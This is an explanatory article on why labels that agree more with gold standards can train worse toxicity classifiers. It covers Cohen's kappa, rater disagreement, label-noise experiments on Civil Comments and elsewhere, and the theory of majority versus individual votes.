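# Why labels that agree better with the gold standard can give worse results on subjective tasks such as toxicity classification

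## What gold labels are, and what it means to agree with them

Toxicity classification means sorting text, usually online comments, into toxic and non-toxic. News sites and social networks do this with classifiers, programs that learn the distinction from comments that people have already labeled. Those people often disagree, but the dataset usually records a single answer per comment, which researchers call the gold label. To find out whether a cheaper group of workers or a language model could take over the labeling, a team counts how often each candidate's labels match the gold labels, and it normally prefers the candidate that matches more often.

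Preferring labels that match gold more often is sensible for many tasks, but it can fail on subjective ones such as toxicity classification, where careful people who understand the question still give different answers. On these tasks, such labels can train a weaker classifier or lead to a false conclusion, partly because of what a gold label leaves out.

### From five votes to one label

Suppose a reader writes "Bless your heart, you actually believed the mayor" under a news story about a city budget. Five raters judge whether the comment is toxic. Three say yes and two say no. The dataset's makers use the majority label, the answer that more than half of the raters gave, so they record the comment as toxic.

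The next comment calls another reader a worthless idiot, and all five raters say it is toxic. It gets the same gold label. The finished dataset keeps neither the vote counts nor a record of who voted how, so nobody can see that one of these decisions was close, or check whether the two dissenters also disagree with the other raters on similar comments.

A gold label based on a 3–2 vote is also unreliable. If 60% of potential raters would find the budget comment toxic, a majority of five raters drawn at random would call it toxic about 68% of the time. The other 32% of the time, the gold label would be "not toxic". For a comment that 90% of potential raters would find toxic, the majority would call it toxic about 99% of the time. So gold labels are reliable when nearly everyone agrees, but on contested items, where a substantial minority rejects the majority label, they depend a good deal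 on which raters were chosen.

Majority voting is only one way to produce gold labels. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes three. In the simplest, one expert labels everything, which is feasible for small datasets but builds that person's biases into them. Larger projects use several experts, typically collecting two or three labels per item, and then settle differences through adjudication, for instance by having the experts discuss them until they agree. Because experts are expensive, the biggest projects use crowdsourcing, paying many workers, mostly non-experts, small sums to label items and then merging their votes.

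These routes can lead to different labels. Uma and colleagues give examples from LabelMe, a collection of photographs with both gold labels and crowd labels. The gold label for one picture is "inside city", but only one worker chose that, while two chose "tall building". The gold label for another is "street", but every worker chose "inside city". A labeler that gave the workers' most common answer would count as wrong on both pictures, although Uma and colleagues regard the workers' answers as acceptable. "Agreement with gold" can therefore mean agreement with most people, with one specialist, or with the outcome of a discussion. For offensive language, Uma and colleagues call it misguided to rely on gold labels at all, because this places one subjective reading above all the others.

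### Counting matches

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which a labeler's answer matches gold. It misleads when one answer is rare. If 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a labeler that flags nothing matches gold on the other 920, so it agrees 92% of the time while finding no toxicity. A labeler that catches 72 of the 80 toxic comments but wrongly flags 92 of the 920 harmless ones makes 100 mistakes, so it agrees 90% of the time. Percentage agreement therefore ranks it below the labeler that flags nothing.

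The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the labeler assigned labels at random but kept its own proportions of toxic and non-toxic. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the agreement that remains after chance agreement "is removed from consideration". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

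The labeler that flags nothing labels every comment "not toxic", and 92% of gold labels are "not toxic", so $P_e = 1 \times 0.92 + 0 \times 0.08 = 0.92$. Its observed agreement is also 0.92, so its kappa is 0. The second labeler flags 164 comments in 1,000, which gives $P_e = 0.164 \times 0.08 + 0.836 \times 0.92 \approx 0.78$ and a kappa of about 0.54, so kappa correctly ranks it above the first.

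Kappa also depends on how common each category is, so the same labeler can have different kappas on different datasets. If half the comments in a new dataset are toxic, and the second labeler still catches nine toxic comments in ten and wrongly flags one harmless comment in ten, it still agrees 90% of the time. But chance agreement falls to 0.5, so kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.80. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) discussed this dependence in *The Kappa Statistic* and thought researchers had largely neglected it.

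Kappa also doesn't depend on which comments within a category a labeler gets wrong. Two labelers can have the same kappa even if one's mistakes are spread across the dataset and the other's are nearly all on comments in one dialect. In a chapter on agreement between annotators, Artstein warns that overall coefficients can mask this kind of variation, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data, not only to accept or reject a labeling scheme, as many projects do.

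### Why raters differ

The dataset records the same vote from the two raters who said that the budget comment was not toxic, whatever their reasons were. One of them may have been hurrying and clicked the wrong button. She may have read "bless your heart" as sympathy, which it sometimes is, or wondered whether "toxic" was meant to include sarcasm. Or she may have recognized the jab and understood the question, but considered jabs a normal part of arguing about mayors.

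*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to tell such cases apart, at least in principle. Raters will disagree less if they have the missing context, relevant expertise or more time. Zhang and colleagues call the disagreement that this removes reducible. Disagreement that comes from differing beliefs and opinions will remain.

Carelessness is the clearest source of reducible disagreement. A hurried rater would change her vote on a second look, so the vote was plainly an error. Ambiguity is harder to classify. The rest of the thread might show that the two commenters are old friends, and the raters might then all agree. But a rater who saw only one sentence and chose one of its two natural readings did nothing wrong; the fault lies in the text or the question. Raters' different standards of offence remain however much context they have. If a platform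 sets its own standard in the instructions, a rater who ignores it makes an error, but without such a rule, a more tolerant rater has made no mistake.

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, draws a similar line between errors, such as slips of attention, and plausible variation. In Plank's view, it makes sense to assume a single true answer to "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not to "Is this comment toxic?" People can agree on one question and disagree on another about the same material. Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, illustrate this with four pictures of animals. People typically agree on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, but not on whether the animal is calm, neutral or playful.

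A majority vote treats every dissenting vote as a mistake, whatever the reason for it. That works well if most dissent comes from carelessness. But if much of it reflects different standards, the majority vote discards information about how people react to the comment, which some researchers would rather use in training. Researchers can seldom tell from the votes alone which situation they are in, and Plank lists separating error from signal as one of the field's open challenges.

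### Reliability and validity

Researchers still have a good reason to care about agreement. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that anyone who builds on hand-labeled data needs to show that the data are reliable, and that the evidence for this is agreement between labelers. Reliability means that the labels would come out the same if somebody did the work again. It is separate from validity, which is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to measure.

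Raters can agree with each other on labels that don't capture toxicity. Raters told to mark a comment as toxic if and only if it contains a word from a list of swear words will agree almost perfectly, and so will the next group. But their labels will miss the budget comment and every other politely worded insult, and will flag comments by people who swear out of delight. A label that changes over time isn't always bad, either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rater may answer differently after a long enough interval because her beliefs have changed.

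Psychologists designing tests met a version of this problem in the 1940s. Under certain conditions, making a test more reliable makes it less valid. This is surprising because measurement errors weaken, or "attenuate", the correlation between a test score and what it is meant to measure, so a more reliable test should be more valid. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954, and *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) retells an explanation that Tucker published in 1946. If all the questions on a test are equally difficult and each is as reliable as possible, the questions correlate perfectly, so anyone who answers one correctly answers all of them correctly. The only possible scores are then zero and full marks, so the test is perfectly consistent but can no longer distinguish a good student from an excellent one.

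Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) give a more recent example in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*. They used an algorithm to pick 75 questions from a pool of 241 quiz questions about health, once for consistency and once for breadth of content. The consistent version scored 0.69, against 0.38 for the broad one, on their measure of how far a single common factor accounts for the scores. But 12 of its 15 questions on healthy behavior were about nutrition, several had "vitamin C" as the right answer, and none covered drug use or personal hygiene. The algorithm had achieved consistency by picking questions that were nearly the same. Steger and colleagues had no outside measure of health to check the scores against, so they showed that the content had narrowed, but not that the scores had lost predictive power. A third version, which balanced the two aims, kept most of the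 consistency (0.63) and a good part of the breadth.

It is debatable how much the paradox matters in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, found that it survives a better statistical treatment, though over a smaller range, and complained that people greatly overestimated how often it occurs in real testing. Tucker himself, quoted in Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, thought it "safer for the reliabilities to be too high". Low reliability also limits prediction, because a score's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49, for example, can't correlate above 0.7 with anything. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* reconciles this limit with the paradox by noting that Cronbach's alpha, the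 statistic that testers usually report, is only a lower bound on reliability. True reliability is worth having, but testers can raise alpha just by choosing questions that resemble each other.

The mechanism in the health quiz also applies to labels. If a project dismisses the raters who most often disagree with their colleagues, its kappa will go up, but it may also lose every rater who hears sympathy in "bless your heart". Raters are not exam questions, though, and test theory does not prove that a more consistent panel trains a worse classifier.

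### The Civil Comments dataset

Researchers who study toxicity labels often use the Civil Comments dataset. Civil Comments was a commenting platform for news sites, and when it shut down in 2017 it left about 2 million public comments as an open archive. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sponsored the labeling. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting dataset in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. It contains some 1.8 million comments, and crowd workers rated each one "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave a conversation. That definition leaves raters to decide what sort of person "someone" is.

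Most comments went to 3 to 10 raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, but a few went to far more, some to thousands. Jigsaw later released the raters' individual votes as well.

The main toxicity label in the dataset is a soft label, the share of raters who found the comment toxic. The budget comment would score 0.6. Converting this share into a gold label requires a threshold. For a public competition on the data, the organizers counted a test comment as toxic if its share was 0.5 or more, according to the data description reproduced on notebook.community. This is not quite a majority vote, because an even split counts as toxic. If one of the five raters changed her mind and no longer found the budget comment toxic, its share would fall to 0.4 and its gold label would change to non-toxic.

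Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all the comments are toxic, the rate used in the kappa example above. The rate varies by subject, from about 14% among comments that mention women to 28% among those that mention gay people. Because kappa depends on how common toxicity is, a labeler with the same habits could get quite different kappas on different parts of the dataset. Borkan and colleagues also assume reliable labels in their measurements, but say this assumption "doesn't hold in all use cases".

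### What "worse" can mean

People want labels for some purpose, which researchers call the downstream use. Labels that agree better with gold can be worse for that use in four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

The most direct way for labels to give worse results is to produce a worse classifier. This can be tested by training the same kind of classifier on two sets of labels for the same comments, one closer to gold than the other, and comparing the classifiers on new comments. If the labels closer to gold produce the worse classifier, the meaning of that result depends on how performance is measured. It is more surprising if that classifier matches gold less often on the new comments. If it does worse only against vote shares, or against the opinions of a particular group, gold may have been the wrong target.

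Training on merged votes can also produce a worse model than training on the individual votes. When the gold label is the majority label, the merged labels match it by definition, while the individual votes on the budget comment match it only three times in five. But the individual votes show how close the decision was, so a model trained on them may give better probabilities even if its yes-or-no answers hardly change.

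Sometimes the labels are used directly rather than to train a model. A developer may want a judge, a language model that scores another system's output in place of human raters. She tries several, picks the one that agrees best with the gold labels on a sample of comments, and uses its scores to decide which outputs to hold back. "Worse" then means that the judge she picked lets through more toxic text, or blocks more harmless text, than one with lower agreement would have.

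Finally, researchers may use the labels directly as data, and their findings may be false as a result. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether conversations become more toxic as they get longer, and uses an automated labeler that agrees with gold 95% of the time. If its mistakes are mostly harmless remarks late in long threads that it flags as toxic, she will find a rise in toxicity that didn't happen. A labeler that was wrong twice as often would not produce this false rise if it flagged harmless remarks and missed toxic ones at the same rates in long threads as in short ones.

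## How fewer label errors can train a worse classifier: a worked example

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random label errors from systematic ones. Random errors vary unpredictably from item to item and push the labels in no consistent direction. Systematic errors recur, for instance on certain topics or in one group's style of writing. Agreement with the gold standard counts both kinds equally, but a classifier learns patterns, and only systematic errors form a pattern. A set of labels with fewer errors can therefore train a worse classifier if more of those errors are systematic.

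### Two sets of labels

This example uses 10,000 comments, of which 800 are toxic, the same rate as in Civil Comments. We assume for now that the gold labels are all correct. Another 1,000 comments are harmless remarks that address somebody as "you", such as "Thank you, I hadn't thought of that." The other 8,200 are harmless and don't address anybody as "you".

Label set A comes from a tired rater who clicks the wrong button on 15% of comments, whatever they contain. Label set B comes from an alert rater with one odd habit. She hears every "you" as an attack, so she labels all 1,000 of the friendly remarks toxic, and she gets everything else right. (Language models that label toxicity can have a milder form of the same habit.)

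| Comments | Number | Toxic labels in set A | Toxic labels in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 800 | 680 | 800 |
| Harmless, with "you" | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Other harmless | 8,200 | 1,230 | 0 |

Set A agrees with the gold standard 85% of the time and set B 90%. Cohen's kappa also ranks B higher, at 0.57 against 0.41 for A, so anyone choosing by agreement would pick set B.

Suppose we train a classifier on each set, and each classifier can recognize these three groups of comments from their text and gives each group its more common training label. In set A, 85% of the toxic comments are labeled "toxic", but only 15% of the comments in each harmless group are. The classifier therefore gets all three groups right and matches gold on every new comment, which makes it more accurate than the rater who labeled its training data. In set B, every friendly "you" remark is labeled "toxic", so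 the classifier flags them all and matches gold 90% of the time. Of every 1,800 comments it flags, 1,000 are harmless. More labels from the same rater wouldn't help, because she would make the same mistake on them.

### Why random errors cancel out

Real gold labels are partly a matter of luck on contested items, so the general argument needs probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment's gold label is "toxic", and suppose a careless rater flips a share $r$ of labels at random. The comment then ends up with a toxic label in one of two ways. Either gold was "toxic" and she left it alone, or gold was "not toxic" and she flipped it:

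$$p(1-r) + (1-p)r = (1-2r)p + r$$

Subtracting one half from the result gives

$$(1-2r)p + r - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $r$ is below one half, $1-2r$ is positive, so the new probability is above one half exactly when $p$ is. The budget comment, for instance, had a 68% chance of a toxic gold label. With 15% of labels flipped, the chance falls to about 63%, so "toxic" is still the more common label.

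The same formula applies to a classifier's error rate. A classifier whose true error rate is $e$ disagrees with randomly flipped labels at a rate of $r + (1-2r)e$, so a better classifier still has a lower measured error rate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) credits this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed this model of random errors in 1988. Against set A, the perfect classifier has an error rate of 15%, and the one that flags every "you" has 22%. Against set B, the perfect classifier has an error rate of 10% and the flawed one has zero, so a developer who trained and tested on set B would see no problem.

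### Where the result stops holding

Random errors cancel out only if there are enough labels. Suppose the classifier has seen one labeled comment from each group. With set A, it has a 15% chance of learning the wrong label for any group, so on average it matches gold 85% of the time. With set B, it matches gold 90% of the time, so the set with higher agreement trains the better classifier. With three comments per group, the majority label in set A is right about 94% of the time, and set A trains the better classifier. With five, the majority label is right 97% of the time.

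Three comments per group is very few, but real comments don't fall into just three groups. They vary in topic, tone and wording, and a classifier may need to learn thousands of distinctions. The number of labels needed also depends on the noise rate. In the guarantee that Diochnos presents, the number sufficient for a given accuracy grows as $1/(1-2r)^2$, where $r$ is the rate of random flips. Raising that rate from 15% to 40% multiplies the number by about twelve.

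The errors must also be unrelated to content, and a low average error rate doesn't make up for errors that aren't. Suppose the alert rater flags only 60% of the friendly "you" remarks. Her labels now agree with gold 94% of the time, but "toxic" is still the more common label for such remarks, so the classifier flags all of them and stays at 90% accuracy, below that of its own training labels. If she flags only 40% of them, the classifier, given enough data, gets every one right. Diochnos describes the same effect as a form of sabotage, in which an attacker can make a classifier wrong about a whole region of the data by flipping just over half of the labels there.

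Even errors that depend only on the correct answer can make a classifier worse if they mostly go in one direction. Suppose raters miss 40% of toxic comments but wrongly flag only 5% of harmless ones. A comment's chance of a toxic label is then $0.05 + 0.55p$, which exceeds one half only when $p$ is above about 0.82. The classifier still catches blatant insults, but it now passes the budget comment as harmless. A higher $p$ still means a higher chance of a toxic label, so the comments stay in the same order. This is true whenever the two error rates add up to less than one, a condition that *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) also adopts. A developer who knows the two rates can therefore correct the classifier by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.325.

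Thresholds other than one half also need care when the flips are even. With 15% random flips, every probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85. A platform that removes only comments with a probability of at least 0.9 would remove nothing, and would have to lower its threshold to 0.78 to get the policy it wanted. Changing the threshold can't fix the classifier trained on set B, because it gives "Thank you" the same probability as a real insult.

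### Deliberately biased labels for Civil Comments

The biased toxicity labels in one early experiment were more like set B than set A. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) asked how best to combine a few good labels with many poor ones. Civil Comments has no such split, so they made one. They treated the human labels as the good ones and produced the poor ones by training nine classifiers on 220,000 comments, stopping the training early, and averaging the nine predictions on other comments. These synthetic labels agreed with the human ones about 95% of the time, but they exaggerated the link between toxicity and the mention of certain identity groups, as classifiers trained on Civil Comments tend to do. The final training data had 878,620 comments with synthetic labels and 46,232 with human ones.

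Nanda and colleagues compared several ways of training the language model BERT. The simplest used the human labels alone, or the whole mixture without distinguishing human from synthetic labels. In others, they marked the synthetic labels for the model or gave it a separate output layer for each source. They also tried loss correction, which assumes that labels in each class have a fixed chance of being flipped. They estimated that the synthetic process turned 5% of non-toxic labels toxic and 40% of toxic labels non-toxic, though they thought the 40% unreliable. Loss correction can correct the uneven flipping described above, but it cannot represent errors that depend on who a comment mentions. Finally, they took each model trained on the mixture and trained it further on the human labels alone.

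Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The model trained only on human labels and the model trained on all the labels, treated alike, both scored between 94.2% and 94.3%. Adding nineteen times as many labels, each about 95% likely to match the human one, made almost no difference. The extra labels did help when used more carefully. Separate output layers raised AUC to 94.7%, and further training on the human labels brought every method to about 94.9%.

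The fairness results were mixed. Two of the three measures were versions of AUC that focus on comments mentioning an identity group, and the models with further training did best on these. But those models also had the highest overall AUC, so they may have been more accurate rather than less biased. The third measure is how often a model gives a higher toxicity score to a harmless comment that mentions the group than to a harmless comment that doesn't. An unbiased model would do so half the time, but every model did so between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. The model trained only on human labels was the least biased by a slight margin, so the synthetic labels added little to the existing bias.

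This doesn't test the worked example, because Nanda and colleagues had no comparison set with the same number of errors placed at random. They repeated the experiment with better synthetic labels, which agreed with the human ones 95.5% of the time. The advantage of further training over indiscriminate training then shrank from 0.6 to 0.1 points of AUC. They were surprised that half a percentage point mattered so much, and warned that their results might be specific to the setting. But the better labels were also less biased, so both the amount of error and its pattern had changed.

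### Separating the amount of error from its pattern

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues later came closer to separating the effect of the number of label errors from the effect of their pattern in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022). They made 70% of the labels in a collection of English news articles wrong at random, and accuracy fell by only about 10%. The small drop makes sense because there were four topics, so the correct one was still the most common label, at 30% against about 23% for each wrong one. On news in Hausa, where simple rules had assigned the topics (for example, a list of African countries and capitals identified the topic "Africa"), about half the labels were wrong and performance fell by up to 35%. But the Hausa dataset was also about fifty times smaller, so the pattern of the errors can't explain the whole difference.

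The clearest comparison comes from malware classification, where the task is to name the family a malicious Android app belongs to. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used family names from experts' reports as the gold standard. They trained classifiers on names from ClarAVy, a tool that combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and on expert labels corrupted to match ClarAVy's error rate. In one version the wrong names were random, and in another they followed ClarAVy's usual confusions. They did the same for Kaspersky, a single antivirus program that disagreed with the experts more often than ClarAVy did. The table shows the results for one of their two classifiers, tested against the expert labels.

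| Training labels | Agreement with experts | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' own | 100% | 97% |
| ClarAVy | 63% | 62% |
| Errors copying ClarAVy's confusions | 63% | 87% |
| Random errors at ClarAVy's rate | 63% | 92% |
| Random errors at Kaspersky's rate | 45% | 90% |

In the last row, the classifier trained on labels that matched gold only 45% of the time was far more accurate than the one trained on real labels that matched it 63% of the time. Two things make this gap larger than it would be for toxicity. First, ClarAVy may group apps correctly but under a name the experts don't use. When Bai and colleagues scored only the grouping, the ClarAVy labels reached 89% and the random errors at Kaspersky's rate 92%. With their other classifier, the ClarAVy labels scored higher, at 88% against 84%. Second, the dataset has 187 families, so random errors are spread thinly across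 many wrong labels. Toxicity has only two labels, and if 55% of them were flipped at random, a classifier would learn the opposite of gold.

For text, the best evidence so far comes from a smaller experiment. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. Random errors in 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points. Replacing 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that the model was most likely to confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. By linear interpolation, 30% random errors would lower accuracy by about 6 points, so labels with 70% agreement and random errors would train a more accurate model than labels with 80% agreement and these more confusable errors. With half the training messages, 20% random errors lowered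 accuracy by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, confirming that random errors do more harm when data are scarce. Random errors also distorted the model's probabilities. At 20%, its average confidence was about 12 points below its accuracy, although Khan and Misri had also used corrupted labels to adjust the confidence. Each noisy result comes from a single training run on messages that a language model wrote, so the exact figures deserve little weight, and the experiment is not evidence about human labels.

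A systematic error also has to be one that the classifier can recognize, as it can from the word "you" in the worked example. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this condition in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using mammograms sorted by whether the breast tissue was dense. Within one subgroup at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories and relabeled their images as not dense. When the subgroup was a random third of the images, the share of its dense images that the model correctly identified fell only from 0.916 to 0.910. When the subgroup was images from Fujifilm machines, which the model could identify perfectly, the share fell from 0.923 to 0.750. Fujifilm supplied under 3% of the images, so this version had less than a tenth as many wrong labels.

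The harm fell almost entirely on the Fujifilm images, and overall accuracy would barely reflect it. The harm was also greater than the majority argument predicts, since 30% is well below one half. This is likely because Stanley and colleagues set one threshold for all images, most of which came from another manufacturer, while the wrong labels had lowered the model's scores for Fujifilm images in particular. Errors in the labels used to set the threshold can do still more damage. When the wrong labels were on Hologic images, which made up 89% of the data, the model caught 0.898 of the dense Hologic images with a threshold set on correct labels, but 0.518 with one set on labels that had the same errors as the training data.

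## Majority labels against individual votes: the theory of Cheng, Asi and Duchi

The experiments on label noise counted every label that differed from the gold standard as a mistake. But when the gold standard is the majority label, many of those differing labels are dissenting votes, which show how close the decision was. In 2022, Cheng, Asi and Duchi worked out mathematically when individual votes train a better classifier and when majority labels are safer.

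### What more raters do to a majority label

Suppose 40% of people would find a comment toxic. If three people drawn at random vote on it, the majority label is "toxic" with probability 0.35. The probability falls to 0.32 with five raters, 0.15 with 25, and 0.02 with 101.

Adding raters makes the majority label more consistent. Two separate panels of three would give the comment the same label only 54% of the time, while two panels of 25 would do so 74% of the time. But with 101 raters, the comment almost always gets the label "not toxic", the same label as a comment that nobody minds. A classifier trained on these labels can't learn that one of the two comments would offend two people in five.

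### A model of how raters vote

The theory covers any task with yes-or-no labels. Applied to toxicity, it describes each comment by a list of numbers, called features, such as how many insults it contains. A rule gives each feature a weight $\theta$, and the weighted sum of the features is the comment's score $s$. All raters share this rule. A logistic curve turns the score into the probability that a rater votes "toxic":

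$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_d x_d$$

At a score of 0, half of raters vote "toxic". At 0.41, 60% do, and at 2.2, 90% do. Raters vote independently and have the same probability of voting "toxic" at a given score, so they disagree by chance and not because they have different standards.

A developer has $n$ comments with $m$ votes each and wants to estimate the weights. She uses logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. She can fit the weights to all $nm$ individual votes, or she can reduce each comment to its majority label and fit them to those $n$ labels. (Fitting all the votes gives the same result as fitting the soft labels, because only the number of votes on each side matters.)

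Her estimate of the weights can be wrong in direction or in scale. The direction is the relative size of the weights, for instance whether an insult counts twice as much as a swear word. Errors in direction cause misclassification, because the direction determines which comments score above zero and therefore every yes-or-no answer. The scale is the overall size of the weights, and errors in it cause poor calibration. Doubling all the weights changes no yes-or-no answer, but it turns a probability of 60% into 69% and one of 90% into 99%.

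### When the model is right

Suppose real raters vote as the model assumes, and the features follow a bell curve. The estimated direction will still vary from one sample of comments to another. When $n$ and $m$ are large, Cheng, Asi and Duchi find that its variance is about

$$\frac{a}{nm}\ \text{ from all votes,} \qquad \frac{b}{n\sqrt{m}}\ \text{ from majority labels,}$$

where $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $n$ or $m$. If the developer collects four times as many votes per comment and uses them all, she cuts the variance to a quarter. If she reduces them to majority labels, she cuts it only to half. So under these assumptions, labels in perfect agreement with gold train the weaker classifier.

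A majority label is informative mainly when the vote could have gone either way. If 30% of people find a comment toxic, a panel of five calls it toxic 16% of the time, but a panel of 25 does so less than 2% of the time. With 25 raters, a comment that fewer than 30% or more than 70% of people find toxic almost always gets the same label. That label shows which side of the boundary between toxic and non-toxic the comment is on, but not how far it is from the boundary. The individual votes do indicate the distance, since a 20–5 split suggests a comment closer to the boundary than a 24–1 split does.

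As $m$ grows, the share of comments with an uncertain majority shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. On those comments, the majority label keeps much of the information in the $m$ votes, nearly two-thirds when opinion is evenly split. The total information in the majority labels therefore grows as $m \times 1/\sqrt{m} = \sqrt{m}$, while the information in the individual votes grows as $m$.

The loss also depends on how many comments are contested. If raters split almost evenly on nearly all comments, majority labels do almost as well as individual votes. If they split that way on very few, adding raters can make the estimated direction less accurate, because the majority labels become so predictable that many rules fit them perfectly and the data do little to distinguish the right one from the others.

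Majority labels also inflate the scale, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. A classifier trained on them learns how often the majority of a panel votes "toxic" rather than how often one person does. If it learns this well from panels of 25, it gives 15% to a comment that 40% of people find toxic, and 85% to one that 60% find toxic. These predictions are correct for panels but overconfident for individuals, and the overconfidence grows with panel size. The estimate from all votes approaches the correct scale.

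The developer can't undo this if she has only the majority labels and doesn't know how many people voted. Cheng, Asi and Duchi prove that a small panel of decided raters and a large panel of less decided raters can produce majority labels with exactly the same statistical pattern. Even if she knows the panel's size and the curve is logistic, her estimate of the scale becomes less precise as the panel grows.

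### When the model is wrong

Real votes need not follow a logistic curve. If one rater in ten clicks at random, for example, about 5% of votes will go the wrong way even on the most blatant insult. Suppose that all raters still share one rule, but the curve that turns scores into votes isn't the one the developer fits. The variance of the direction from all votes is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{V}{m}\right)$$

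where $V$ reflects chance in the voting and $B$ reflects the mismatch between the curves. More votes per comment shrink $V/m$ but don't affect $B$, so eventually only more comments help. The variance from majority labels still falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

Extra votes give the developer a more exact vote share for each comment, but her curve can't match those shares. The mismatch shifts the weights in a direction that depends on which comments are in the sample. Majority voting removes most of the mismatch. Far from the boundary, the majority label is nearly always the same whatever the exact shape of the curve. Close to the boundary, any smooth curve is almost a straight line, and its slope affects only the scale of the weights.

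We can roughly estimate how many votes per comment majority labels need to outperform individual votes. The two methods are identical with one vote per comment, so we set the variance there to 1. We also treat the rates as exact, though the theory guarantees them only for large panels.

| Votes per comment | All votes, right curve | All votes, $B = 0.1$ | All votes, $B = 0.25$ | Majority labels |
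|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 81 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

If the mismatch accounts for a tenth of the initial variance, majority labels do as well as individual votes only once each comment has 81 votes, but if it accounts for a quarter, nine are enough. Most comments in Civil Comments have 3 to 10 raters, so on these figures majority labels would do better there only if the mismatch were large.

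The same formulas suggest that, for a fixed number of votes, collecting one vote on each of many comments gives a variance at least as low as collecting several votes on each of fewer comments, whether the curve is right or wrong. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for test data. Collecting a single label on each of more items is better than collecting majority labels on fewer items for finding out which of two classifiers is more accurate.

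### When more data doesn't help

Under convenient assumptions about the features, a wrong curve only makes the estimate more variable, and the developer still finds the right direction with enough comments. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) drop those assumptions and prove that a classifier fitted to individual labels can then end up almost at right angles to the correct direction, however much data it has.

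A made-up example shows how individual votes can mislead. Suppose a third of comments contain no insults, a third contain one and a third contain ten. The only feature is the number of insults, and the score is a constant plus a weight times that number.

| Insults | People who find it toxic | Classifier fitted to all votes | Classifier fitted to majority labels (25 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 0% |
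| 1 | 60% | 38% | 85% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 100% |

Opinion changes sharply between no insults and one, then levels off, and this model can't reproduce both. When fitted to all the votes, it classifies comments with one insult as harmless, although most people disagree, and adding comments or votes won't correct this. When fitted to majority labels from 25 raters, it gets every yes-or-no answer right, because a cutoff between no insults and one separates those labels almost perfectly. Five raters would also be enough here, but three would not. The model fitted to majority labels still gives probabilities that are wrong as estimates of what people think.

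Cheng and Duchi prove a general version of this. If the kind of rule the developer is fitting includes one that always matches the majority opinion, and no item splits opinion exactly evenly, then classifiers fitted to majority labels approach the best possible accuracy as the number of raters grows. They also show that with three or more categories, even a slight error in the assumed curve can tilt the classifier fitted to individual labels. Both results in favor of majority labels assume that the number of raters grows without limit, which Cheng and Duchi concede is "perhaps unsatisfying". In the example, a more flexible model that could learn a separate probability for each number of insults would also solve the problem. It would learn 10%, 60% and 90% from the individual votes, and get both the answers and the shares right.

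### Learning the curve and the raters' reliability

Cheng, Asi and Duchi analyze a repair along these lines, in which the developer estimates the curve instead of assuming it. She first finds a rough direction, for example from data she has set aside, and uses it to score every comment. She then finds the rising curve that best fits the votes at each score. Finally, she uses that curve to refit the weights to all the votes. If her curve approaches the true one as the data grow, the variance again falls as $1/m$.

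The repair also works for raters who differ in reliability. Each rater $j$ has a number $\alpha_j$ that multiplies the score $s$, so she votes "toxic" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j s})$. A rater with an $\alpha$ of zero votes at random, and one with a very high $\alpha$ almost always follows the rule. The developer needs good estimates of these numbers and can use algorithms designed for crowdsourcing to make them.

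Dawid and Skene introduced the classic algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when the true answers were unknown. For toxicity labels, it can start from the majority labels and estimate how often each rater departs from them, separately for toxic and harmless comments. It then recalculates the probability that each comment is toxic, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

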